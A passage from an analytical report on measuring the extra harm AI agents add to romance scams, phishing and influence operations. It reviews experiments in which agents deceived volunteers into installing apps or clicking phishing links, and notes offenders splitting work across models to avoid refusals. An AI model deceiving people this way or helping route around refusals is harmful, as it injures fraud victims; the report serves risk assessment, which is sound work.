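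Estimates of laundered money provide a check that doesn't depend on victims coming forward. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, or about $19 billion a year worldwide. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2024 that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. The estimates cover different places and kinds of fraud, but both suggest that the industry takes tens of billions of dollars over a few years.

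Estimates of the workforce are just as rough. The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia might be held in compounds and forced to run scams. INTERPOL said in 2025 that traffickers had brought people from 66 countries to scam centres. Multiplying the 500 suspected sites by the 300 people in the Myanmar division gives 150,000, which is close to the UN's figures but does little to confirm them, because one site can house several companies and each company can have several divisions.

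Any such count has to allow for defences, including police action. The FBI's Operation Level Up contacts people while scammers are still taking their money. HSToday reports that since 2024 the operation has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, or about $60,000 per victim notified. That saving belongs in the baseline, since the FBI would make the same calls if the scammers had no agents. If an agent reduced the saving by warning victims to expect a call from a fake FBI officer, the extra losses would be marginal harm.

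Police also raid compounds, so it is a mistake to treat capacity as fixed. For example, raids might cut an organisation's takings from $8 million to $4 million next year if it depended on a building full of workers. If it moved the conversations to agents on rented servers and still took $8 million, the agents would have added $4 million even though losses had not risen. It is also possible to overestimate how much raids reduce takings, because an organisation that loses one site may move its staff to another. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught, which suggests that most people who run these scams are free to start again.

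### SaferAI's baseline without AI

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to turn patchy evidence of this sort into a repeatable estimate. Its *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks expected harm into four factors:

harm per year = offenders × attempts per offender × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI's researchers estimate each factor from base rates (how often something has happened in the past) and case histories, then ask an expert in the field to review the whole model. To test the review, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. He objected to all three. This is a good sign, but they tested only one reviewer, and they admit that experts who see a finished model may stay too close to its numbers.

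The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, includes a worked baseline for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It assumes ten criminal groups that each attack 200 small or medium-sized companies a year. About 6.4% of the attacks succeed, at an average cost to the victim of roughly $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

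The 6.4% success rate already reflects existing defences, which help to explain why the other attacks fail. A successful attack brings in about $165,000 in ransom on average, after allowing for victims who refuse to pay, and costs the victim another $650,000 in recovery. Measuring harm by the criminals' takings would therefore miss four-fifths of it.

The researchers then checked whether the answer was believable. It implies ransom income of about $2.1 million for each group of ten, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they thought plausible. It also implies about $600 million in ransoms worldwide if an estimated 3,000 people work in the same trade, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The same check can be applied to the invented scam organisation, whose $8 million comes to $40,000 per member of staff. That has to cover food, housing, guards and launderers before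 any profit.

The ransomware data also show how easily an exceptional case can pass for a typical one. In a 2023 survey of companies of about this size, the median ransom demand was $330,000 and the mean was $1.7 million, because a few demands were enormous. The survey also appears to have asked companies about their most significant attack, which would push both figures up. Evidence about criminals is skewed in the same way, because the groups that appear in court cases and news reports are often the ones that stole the most. A baseline built on those groups will be too high. An analyst who assumes that every group is already excellent might then wrongly conclude that an agent adds nothing, even when it helps a mediocre group.

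In SaferAI's phishing scenario, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 researches a small company or regional bank, gets into an email account by phishing, and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. The historical examples are a man who redirected $470,000 by posing as a construction worker and a California couple who redirected $2.8 million. These cases show that the method works, but the amounts are not a sensible guess at what the average amateur makes.

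Of SaferAI's nine scenarios, this phishing scenario had the largest proportional increase in risk from the AI systems of late 2025. The reasons given were that AI helps to write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. The estimates came from a language model playing five experts. Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware scenario, where they gave much larger increases than the model did, some more than ten times as large. The phishing estimate might therefore be too low. It also rests on two benchmarks of hacking skill, and SaferAI's researchers list the lack of a benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or money) as a limitation. They advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

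Most of the data behind SaferAI's baselines come from the last two or three years. SaferAI argues that this period is close enough to a world without AI because models could solve few hacking tasks at the time. That argument is reasonable for ransomware but weaker for phishing, because a model that can't break into anything can still write a convincing email. If offenders were already using AI to write phishing emails in 2024, a baseline from that year includes some of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

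### What human-run influence operations achieved

An influence operation's staff and posts are easier to count than the harm it does. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose employees posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 US election. According to a 2018 US indictment, it employed hundreds of people, and by July 2016 more than 80 of them worked on the project aimed at the United States.

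In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) compared Americans' survey answers with the posts that reached them through accounts they followed. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian campaign's posts, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. Users saw far more posts from ordinary news media and politicians than from the campaign. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the campaign and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

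Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017*. They tracked 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users and found that interacting with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour over a month. Those who interacted with the accounts tended to be heavy Twitter users with a strong interest in politics, whose minds are presumably harder to change.

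If the existing product barely works, making it more cheaply adds little harm. Kapoor and colleagues made this one of their objections to Musser's cost model. Suppose an office with 500 accounts changes 50 votes in a region of a million voters. Agents that wrote ten times as many posts would change 500 votes if the effect grew in proportion. The actual number would probably be lower, because many of the extra posts would reach the same heavy users.

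Five hundred votes can still decide a very close election, and neither study was precise enough to rule out an effect of that size. Both studies looked only at one organisation's activity on Twitter. The Russian agency had aims besides changing votes, and it persuaded some Americans to attend rallies that its employees had organised from abroad. An analyst who assumes a baseline of zero would count everything achieved by an operation run by AI agents as marginal, including results that human-run operations had already achieved.

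Public posts are also a poor guide to what an agent could do in private conversation. The Russian agency's employees couldn't have had a long private conversation with each of a million voters, so its record is weak evidence of how many votes such conversations would change.

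## Comparing the agent with human operators, with and without AI tools

Researchers can test private conversations directly by giving people and AI systems the same task, as several teams have done since 2024 for phishing emails, romance-baiting and political persuasion. In most of these experiments the people had no AI tools, so the results measure how much AI adds altogether, not how much an agent would add to an organisation whose staff already use a chatbot.

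### Separating autonomy from AI tools

An experiment that could separate the two would have three groups, or arms. The researchers would assign each target at random to an unaided operator, an assisted operator or an agent, and all three would ask for the same thing, such as installing an app. The agent's total gain then splits into two parts:

agent − unaided = (assisted − unaided) + (agent − assisted)

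The first bracket is the tool effect, which is what AI adds while a person stays in charge. The second is the autonomy effect, the only part that comes from letting the AI run the conversation. In the invented example, takings are $8 million for operators without AI tools, $9 million for operators with them and $10 million for the agent, so each effect is worth $1 million. The percentage increases compound instead of adding up. The tools raise takings by 12.5% and the agent raises them by a further 11.1%, which gives a total increase of 25% (1.125 × 1.111 ≈ 1.25).

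An experiment without an assisted arm measures only the total gain, but the autonomy effect should be no larger than that. Operators can ignore a tool that doesn't help them, so assisted operators should do at least as well as unaided ones. This reasoning fails if the tools make operators perform worse, for instance because operators paste in replies without reading them.

The size of the autonomy effect depends on how much the assisted operators already leave to the AI. An operator who pastes in every AI reply unchanged sends the same words as an agent built on the same model. The agent can then differ only in its speed, its hours, the number of conversations it can hold at once, and its decisions about whom to approach and when to ask for money. An experiment that measures only success per conversation will miss most of these differences.

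Suppose, with invented figures, that an unaided operator holds 20 conversations a month and wins over 5% of the targets, or one victim. An assisted operator holds 30 and wins over 6%, or 1.8 victims, and an agent holds 300 and wins over 4%, or 12 victims. The autonomy effect is then negative per conversation (4% against 6%) but amounts to 10.2 extra victims per month, provided that the organisation has enough specialists and launderers to take money from them all. Experiments can estimate the success rates, but an analyst has to get the number of conversations from evidence about real operations.

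### What operators in scam compounds already use

For romance-baiting, at least in large organisations, the realistic comparison is a human operator who uses AI tools. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders who described using ChatGPT daily to polish an operator's draft, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. After weeks of training, operators copied text into ChatGPT and pasted the result back. Thirty of the 34 mentioned using VPNs (services that hide a user's location) to reach it, and managers told staff to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

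Automation was much less common. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described automation pilots, such as generating many versions of an opening message or having one worker use AI to reply to several victims at once. Some organisations used bots to send the greetings, and a person took over when somebody answered. Nobody reported an agent that handled the whole trust-building stage, let alone a complete scam.

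Translation shows how large the effect of AI tools can be. One insider spoke no English and relied on ChatGPT to write in it, which worked much better than Google Translate. Without ChatGPT, this person could probably have won over very few English-speaking victims. An analyst who compared an agent with the same person unaided would credit the agent with overcoming a language barrier that ChatGPT had already overcome.

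Interviews with 34 people can't establish how common these practices are across the industry, and they provide little evidence about lone fraudsters or influence operations. The interviews ended in 2025, so some of the pilots may have become routine since. An analyst with a baseline date in late 2026 would need to check this before assuming that the staff still send every message themselves.

### The seven-day experiment

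Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could build trust on its own. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted two partners, a person and an agent, without knowing that either was an AI. The researchers asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people).

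The human partners worked at the first author's university and had six hours of training over two days. Gressel and colleagues call the human result a conservative estimate of what a criminal organisation can do, because the partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice and the desperation of someone working under threat. But underestimating human performance makes the agent's lead look larger, which overstates its marginal risk.

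Workers in compounds manage dozens of conversations at once. The university staff who served as the human partners probably had far fewer, so they could give each volunteer more attention, which might have made them more effective than real operators. Their inexperience seems likely to matter more, but nobody has measured either effect.

The requests also differed, since the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. If volunteers found the productivity app more useful, some of the gap comes from the app rather than from who recommended it. The researchers could have avoided this by randomizing which partner recommended which app.

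The statistical evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but they report p-values only for the trust scores. Because each volunteer dealt with both partners, the appropriate test counts only those who complied with one partner but not the other. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as theirs if each of them had been equally likely to comply with either partner. That probability depends on how many people installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report.

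| Installed both apps | Only the agent's app | Only the human partner's app | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The result passes the usual 0.05 threshold only if everyone who complied with the human partner also complied with the agent. This is possible, since some people will agree to most requests. If the two decisions were unrelated, about two people would have installed both, giving a p-value of around 0.11. The evidence on trust is stronger. Volunteers gave the agent higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007) and emotional trust (p = 0.004), although the differences in perceived reliability and online trust were not significant.

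Even if the 28-point gap is real, it combines the effects of AI assistance and autonomy, because the experiment had no arm in which human operators used AI tools. If assisted operators would have persuaded 40% of the volunteers, the autonomy effect would be 6 points. An assisted operator could reproduce some of what volunteers liked about the agent. One volunteer praised it as a good listener who was interested in everything he said, and a person who pasted in replies from the same model would probably give a similar impression. The agent's availability would be harder to match. Volunteers sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, perhaps partly because it could answer when the human operator was busy.

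Gressel and colleagues suggest that the threat to real victims may be greater, since their volunteers were probably better at spotting online deception than most targets. But more vulnerable targets would also be easier for human scammers to deceive, so we can't tell from this whether the gap between the agent and human operators would widen. Newer models could widen it, as the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are old by 2026 standards. An analyst shouldn't use the ratio of 46 to 18 to multiply an organisation's $8 million by 2.5, because installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings, and the volunteers had agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas most people would ignore a message from a stranger.

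### Phishing emails from experts and from AI

An earlier trial came closer to having all three arms. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They counted how many clicked a link:

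- ordinary spam, reworked until it got past email filters: 12%
- an email by human experts: 54%
- emails that an AI tool researched, wrote and sent by itself: 54%
- emails from the same tool, with a person checking and sometimes correcting them: 56%

Taken at face value, the tool effect is about 2 points and the autonomy effect is about −2 points, so the agent does no better than the experts. But each arm had only around 25 people, so these differences mean very little. The published percentages imply 14 clicks in each of the two AI arms, out of 26 people for the tool alone and 25 for the tool with a person. A 95% confidence interval for the autonomy effect runs from roughly 29 points worse to 25 points better. The trial does show that all three kinds of targeted email did far better than the spam.

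In the fourth arm, the tool did the work and a person reviewed it, which is closer to a supervised agent than to an assisted operator, such as a scam compound worker who asks ChatGPT for a translation. The reviewers changed the text of 48% of the emails, mostly by a word or two, and corrected the background research in 8%. Heiding and colleagues note that in studies from the previous year AI had needed human help to match experts. The autonomy effect for a single email may therefore have gone from clearly negative to about zero within a year, so any estimate of it should include a date.

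The experts were also at a disadvantage that the 54% doesn't reflect. They sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join a research project, while the AI tool wrote a separate email for each person based on that person's work and interests. The result might have been different if the experts had personalised theirs too. When the researchers tried doing this by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per person, including 23 minutes of background research.

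This matters for their economic analysis, which finds that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The analysis assumes that human experts spend 30 minutes on every email, but the email that achieved 54% was a single text sent to the whole group. It therefore combines the success rate of a shared email with the labor cost of individually written ones. A fair human baseline would use either the shared email, with half an hour of work spread over all its recipients, or individually written emails, with their own measured success rate. Heiding and colleagues plausibly expect shared emails to work less well on larger and more varied groups, but that is a reason to test the human method at that scale.

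The choice of baseline became more important as others repeated the numbers. In its 2025 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft gave a click-through rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing, "a 4.5× increase" on the 12% for standard attempts. These figures match Heiding and colleagues' AI and spam arms, but the comparison omits their human experts, who also reached 54%. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeated the comparison, along with the claim of 50 times the profit. A 4.5-fold increase could be about right for an offender who would otherwise have sent ordinary spam, but the same data show no increase in click-through rate for one who could have written a competent targeted email.

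More recent studies haven't settled the matter, because they measure what people think of an email instead of what they do with it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared how suspicious people found three AI-written phishing emails and three real ones from an industry database. Each set was shown to a different group, mixed with two harmless emails. The researchers didn't send live attacks, for ethical reasons. Real emails are an attractive baseline because offenders actually send them, but offenders may have used AI to write some of them. If so, the study compares AI with a mixture of AI and human writing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes earlier findings on the persuasiveness of AI phishing as mixed. Its own survey varied how much workplace detail the AI used and asked people how convincing the messages were. The participants knew the messages were simulated phishing. The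 results can help explain why some AI emails work better than others, but the survey didn't compare them with emails from human operators.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

The strongest human comparators so far come from studies of political persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

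The study tested the same kind of AI against five groups. These included random laypeople, who were ordinary online survey workers, and selected laypeople, who were the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers. There were also debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

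| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
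| Coached elite debaters | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid research, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The table shows how much a weak comparator can enlarge the gap between AI and people. The AI moved people by roughly 13 points in every comparison. Its lead was 8.2 points over random laypeople and half that over coached debaters. Someone who had compared it only with random laypeople would have reported that AI was 2.7 times as persuasive as people, whereas the comparison with uncoached debaters gives about 1.6 times. High pay doesn't guarantee a strong comparator, since the canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople, who earned about a sixth as much per hour. The canvassers' experience was presumably mostly in spoken conversation.

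The AI's win over every group is still striking. Gressel and colleagues' experiment left open whether the agent had won only because its rivals were amateurs. Here the debaters chose the topics, could earn a bonus for each conversation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. The coached debaters had also practised against the AI and seen what it would have said at each point in their old conversations.

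Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to do so, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then limited the AI to the length and speed of a human reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number correlated closely with how far people changed their minds.

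This is the paper's most useful finding for the three-arm design because it suggests what an assisted operator could have achieved. Hackenburg and colleagues blocked copying and pasting in the experiments to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the people down. A compound worker with ChatGPT open in another window can paste in 300 words of fluent argument in a few seconds, so his success per conversation might be close to the AI's. If so, most of the AI's lead over the debaters comes from a tool that human operators could also use, and autonomy would matter mainly for the number of conversations. This is an inference from the results, and an experiment that allowed pasting could test it.

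It is also unclear how much of this applies to romance-baiting, which depends more on weeks of friendly chat than on a rapid supply of facts. The fourth experiment was a little closer to a scam because it involved money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence. The paper's summary describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

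The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, but the ratio isn't, because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead is held at 14.7 pence, the AI would be about eleven times as effective as the canvassers at the bottom of that range and little more than twice as effective at the top. The donors also knew that they were in a study and had just received the pound they were giving away, and nobody has shown that the advantage would be similar for someone's savings.

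Most of the effect on attitudes didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, though the ratio between the two effects rose. They found no lasting effect on donations from either the AI or the humans. An influence operation aimed at an election next week would gain from the AI's initial 5.6-point lead. One that tries to change opinion for years would have to talk to the same people repeatedly, and the study doesn't show whether that works.

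For influence operations, even the laypeople may be too strong a baseline. If the existing operation consists of public posts, most of the voters an AI talks to would otherwise have had no private conversation with the operation's staff. For them, the marginal effect of a conversation is close to the full 13 points at first and about 2 points some months later. The effect is smaller if the conversation replaces another source of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question, and also note that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid study.

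The AI systems in these experiments did less than a full agent would. The researchers supplied the participants, the topic and the basic strategy, and each conversation lasted a few minutes. The results are therefore evidence about skill in conversation. Finding targets, getting them to reply and keeping up a deception are separate tasks on which an agent might do better or worse than a person.

### Choosing the human comparator

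The right human comparator is the person the offender would otherwise have used, who is usually less skilled than a world debating champion but more skilled than a university employee with six hours of training. Comparing the agent with a champion is useful for testing whether AI can beat people at all, but it will understate what the agent adds to an ordinary organisation, while comparing it with a novice will overstate this.

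*Skill.* For romance-baiting, the closest lawful substitute might be people who have worked in telephone sales or customer support, with a few weeks of training on realistic scripts. The study should have enough operators that one unusually good or bad one doesn't determine the result. If five operators each talked to 300 people, there would be 1,500 conversations, but the result would still depend heavily on those five operators. Hackenburg and colleagues used 295 human persuaders and accounted for differences between them in the analysis.

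Scam workers face quotas, debts and violence, which no experiment can ethically reproduce. Researchers could instead pay some operators a £10 bonus for each success and others no bonus. If the bonus made little difference, the operators' lack of motivation would be less of a worry. If it made a large difference, the published gap between agent and human would probably be too wide. Pressure can also make people work worse, so a bonus is only a rough guide to the effect of coercion.

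An experiment can reasonably give the agent and the operators the same number of minutes per target, which tests their skill, or let each work at its natural pace, which also takes into account the agent's speed and constant availability. The operators should also have a realistic workload, because someone who handles three conversations will remember more about each target than someone who handles forty.

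Assisted operators should have the same model as the agent, permission to copy and paste, and practice in using the model. Otherwise, the estimated effect of autonomy will include the difference between two models, or between a trained and an untrained user. Staff in scam compounds also have prepared scripts, purchased profiles and colleagues to consult. Researchers should give the operators anything they give the agent, such as background information on each target or a strategy that proved effective in earlier studies.

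Researchers should randomly assign targets to the agent or to human operators with or without AI tools, and make the same request in every arm. The targets should resemble the people offenders approach, including those who would never volunteer for a study on making friends online. A study restricted to students could overestimate or underestimate the autonomy effect if, for example, older people respond more to patience and younger people to quick replies.

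The comparison between the agent and the assisted operators needs the most targets, because that difference is likely to be the smallest. If about half the targets comply, detecting a gap of 5 percentage points with 80% probability takes roughly 1,550 people in each arm, compared with about 25 in the phishing trial. A smaller study can still be worth running, but researchers should report "no significant difference" with its confidence interval, so that readers don't mistake it for evidence that the agent and the assisted operators are equally effective.

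*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemical and biological risks, has requirements that would transfer easily to scams. Researchers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences between the humans' test and the AI's. If researchers have no human baseline, they should explain why and say what they used instead. By this standard, a paper on scam agents should state prominently that the two partners recommended different apps, and a company that quotes a 4.5-fold increase should say that the comparison was with ordinary spam.

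Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results as differences against each declared baseline, whether people alone, an earlier system or no system. In a three-arm experiment, this adds one line to the results. If an agent persuaded 46% of targets, assisted operators 40% and unaided operators 18%, the researchers would report gains of 6 points over assisted operators and 28 points over unaided ones. Readers could then use the figure that matches how the organisation they are assessing already works.

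## Comparing the agent with one built on an open-weight model

A company that finds scammers running agents on its model can close their accounts, but the scammers can then download an open-weight model, connect it to the same software and continue. If the replacement worked as well and cost no more, victims would lose as much as before, so the commercial model would have added nothing to the harm. The open-weight baseline follows this reasoning, which is why the agent in the invented example adds only $200,000 a year to victims' losses, although the offenders who use it take $10 million.

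The argument relies on two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an agent built on the open-weight model would do nearly as well, which researchers can test in an experiment. The second is that offenders would switch to it, which depends on their knowledge, equipment and habits. A high benchmark score for the open-weight model supports only the first claim.

### The model-swap test

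To test performance, researchers can build one agent, run it on the commercial model for a random half of the targets and on the open-weight model for the rest, and keep everything else the same.

Changing the model while keeping everything else the same takes some care, because an agent is mostly ordinary software built around a model. In the seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the software broke long replies into short messages, added typos and delays, restarted conversations that had gone quiet and kept summaries of each day's chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the conversation, while GPT-4o wrote the summaries and replaced Claude during outages. A proper swap has to replace both models, because an agent with only Claude replaced would still depend on a commercial model for its memory.

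The researchers also have to choose an open-weight model that the offender could run. An organisation with 200 staff might run the best one available on the baseline date, while a lone fraudster might be limited to the best one that fits on a home computer's graphics card. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, models of that size match the best models' performance within a year or less. The fraudster's realistic alternative could therefore be up to a year behind the best models.

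Instructions written for one model may work badly with another. If the researchers spend a month adapting the agent to the commercial model and a day adapting it to the open-weight one, they will underestimate the open-weight one, so they should spend the same amount of time on each. They should also allow for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. A scam organisation could fine-tune an open-weight model on old chats that ended in a payment. Kapoor and colleagues note that some companies let customers fine-tune closed models too, but usually with more restrictions and at higher cost.

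Suppose, with invented figures, that each version of the agent holds 300 conversations a month. Fine-tuning costs $2,400, spread over a year.

| Version | Victims per month | Monthly cost | Cost per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 12 | $900 | $75 |
| Open-weight model as downloaded | 9 | $450 | $50 |
| Open-weight model after fine-tuning | 11 | $650 | $59 |

At $8,000 per victim, the commercial model adds $24,000 a month in losses over the open-weight model as downloaded, but only $8,000 over the fine-tuned version. Leaving out fine-tuning would therefore triple the estimate of marginal harm. The difference in running costs hardly matters for scams, because the money taken from one extra victim covers several months of running either model. It would matter much more for propaganda, where a single post earns no money.

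The monthly cost depends on where the offender runs the model. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between a user's own computers, general cloud services and companies that specialise in hosting models. The specialised hosts know which models their customers use, so they could work with developers to monitor those customers. An offender who rents an open-weight model from such a host has therefore not entirely escaped supervision, and evaluators who use the host's prices should report this. They should also keep the commercial version's normal safeguards in place during the test, because an offender would have to deal with refusals and closed accounts.

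Even with 1,550 targets per model, as in the comparison with human operators, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.5 percentage points either side of the measured gap. To conclude that the commercial model adds little, researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole interval is below that size.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The nearest thing to a published model-swap test concerns hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models on the same tasks. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

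A scam that lasts for weeks resembles the long attack more than the short tasks, so the larger gap, on the long attack, may be more relevant. But AISI considers that gap weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Trouble with planning would probably affect scams too, but hacking skill might not matter to someone whose agent only chats.

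The open-weight models were cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI based these figures on developers' advertised prices for their own services. An offender who ran a private copy would have to pay for hardware instead, so the savings could be much smaller.

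For general ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimates by Epoch AI and AISI range from about three to ten months:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
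|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate for general ability, the lag would be nearly eight months. According to the same analysis, private tests might exaggerate the gap because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts that may degrade them.

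The lag also changes with each release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart but remained far behind the leading US models on hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

None of these figures measures persuasion or fraud, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. A four-month lag could make no difference to a scam if models were already friendly and fluent enough a year ago, but a large difference if only the newest models can remember a victim's family, job and worries for six weeks without contradicting themselves.

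Few studies directly compare open and closed models on persuasion or fraud. Gressel and colleagues ran their agent only on commercial models. AISI has published large experiments in *Science* on what makes conversational AI persuasive, but how much an offender would lose by changing models is a different question. No published study appears to have run the same agent on both a commercial model and an open-weight one in conversations lasting several days.

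Until someone runs that study, an analyst can only give a range. In the invented example, suppose the open-weight agent might do anywhere from 20% worse than the commercial agent to equally well. If it did equally well, the commercial agent would add nothing. If it did 20% worse, it would bring in $8 million. Offenders would then do better with assisted operators, who bring in $9 million. The commercial agent would therefore add between nothing and $1 million.

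Even a well-measured lag has to be converted into harm over time. If the commercial agent earns offenders an extra $200,000 a year and an open-weight model catches up after four months, the agent's release adds about $67,000. The figure will be higher if offenders are slow to adopt the open-weight model, or if the company keeps releasing better agents so that the gap never closes.

### Would offenders switch?

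Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing the total risk of misuse. Offenders must already know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The conditions assume that the two models are equally capable, and they may not be the only ones needed. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and think offenders would probably benefit from combining models. The same conditions must hold before an analyst can assume that offenders would replace a commercial agent with an open-weight one at no loss.

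Large scam organisations probably know about open-weight models. Gressel and colleagues report that some of them employ software teams with AI specialists. Some managers also tell staff to avoid Chinese models, so they must know that these models exist. A lone fraudster may have heard only of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues point out that offenders may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one, and the insiders' reliance on ChatGPT is consistent with this.

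The availability of capable open-weight models clearly did not lead these organisations to use them. Such models existed throughout the interviews, yet staff used VPNs to reach an American company's service. The ban on Chinese models matters because the leading open-weight models in the AISI and Epoch AI comparisons are Chinese. The managers' fear of surveillance is reasonable for a service hosted in China. A copy running on the organisation's own computers needn't send anything to China, but the interviews don't show whether the ban covered such copies or whether managers would trust them.

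These organisations may still be able to switch. The interviews describe what staff used while ChatGPT was available, and the baseline concerns what they would use if it were not. A VPN is cheap, so paying for one shows only a mild preference for ChatGPT. An organisation with its own programmers could probably set up an open-weight model within weeks if it lost access. Staff who copy and paste from a website might hardly notice the change once someone else had set up the model. A fraudster without a programmer might give up, or go back to writing his own messages.

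The condition about combining models looks weakest for scams. Gressel and colleagues' agent used models from two companies and could fall back on one when the other was unavailable. An offender could do the same with a commercial model and an open-weight one, and would lose less if the company closed his account. He could also use the commercial model for weeks of harmless-looking conversation and the open-weight model for the investment pitch that the commercial one might refuse to write.

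A test that only swaps one model for the other will miss any gain from using both. Suppose offenders would take $10 million with the commercial model alone, $9.8 million with the open-weight model alone, and $10.5 million with both. If offenders already have the open-weight model, the commercial model adds $700,000, not the $200,000 difference between the two models used alone. Researchers can check for this by also testing a version of the agent that can use both.

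### What monitoring can achieve

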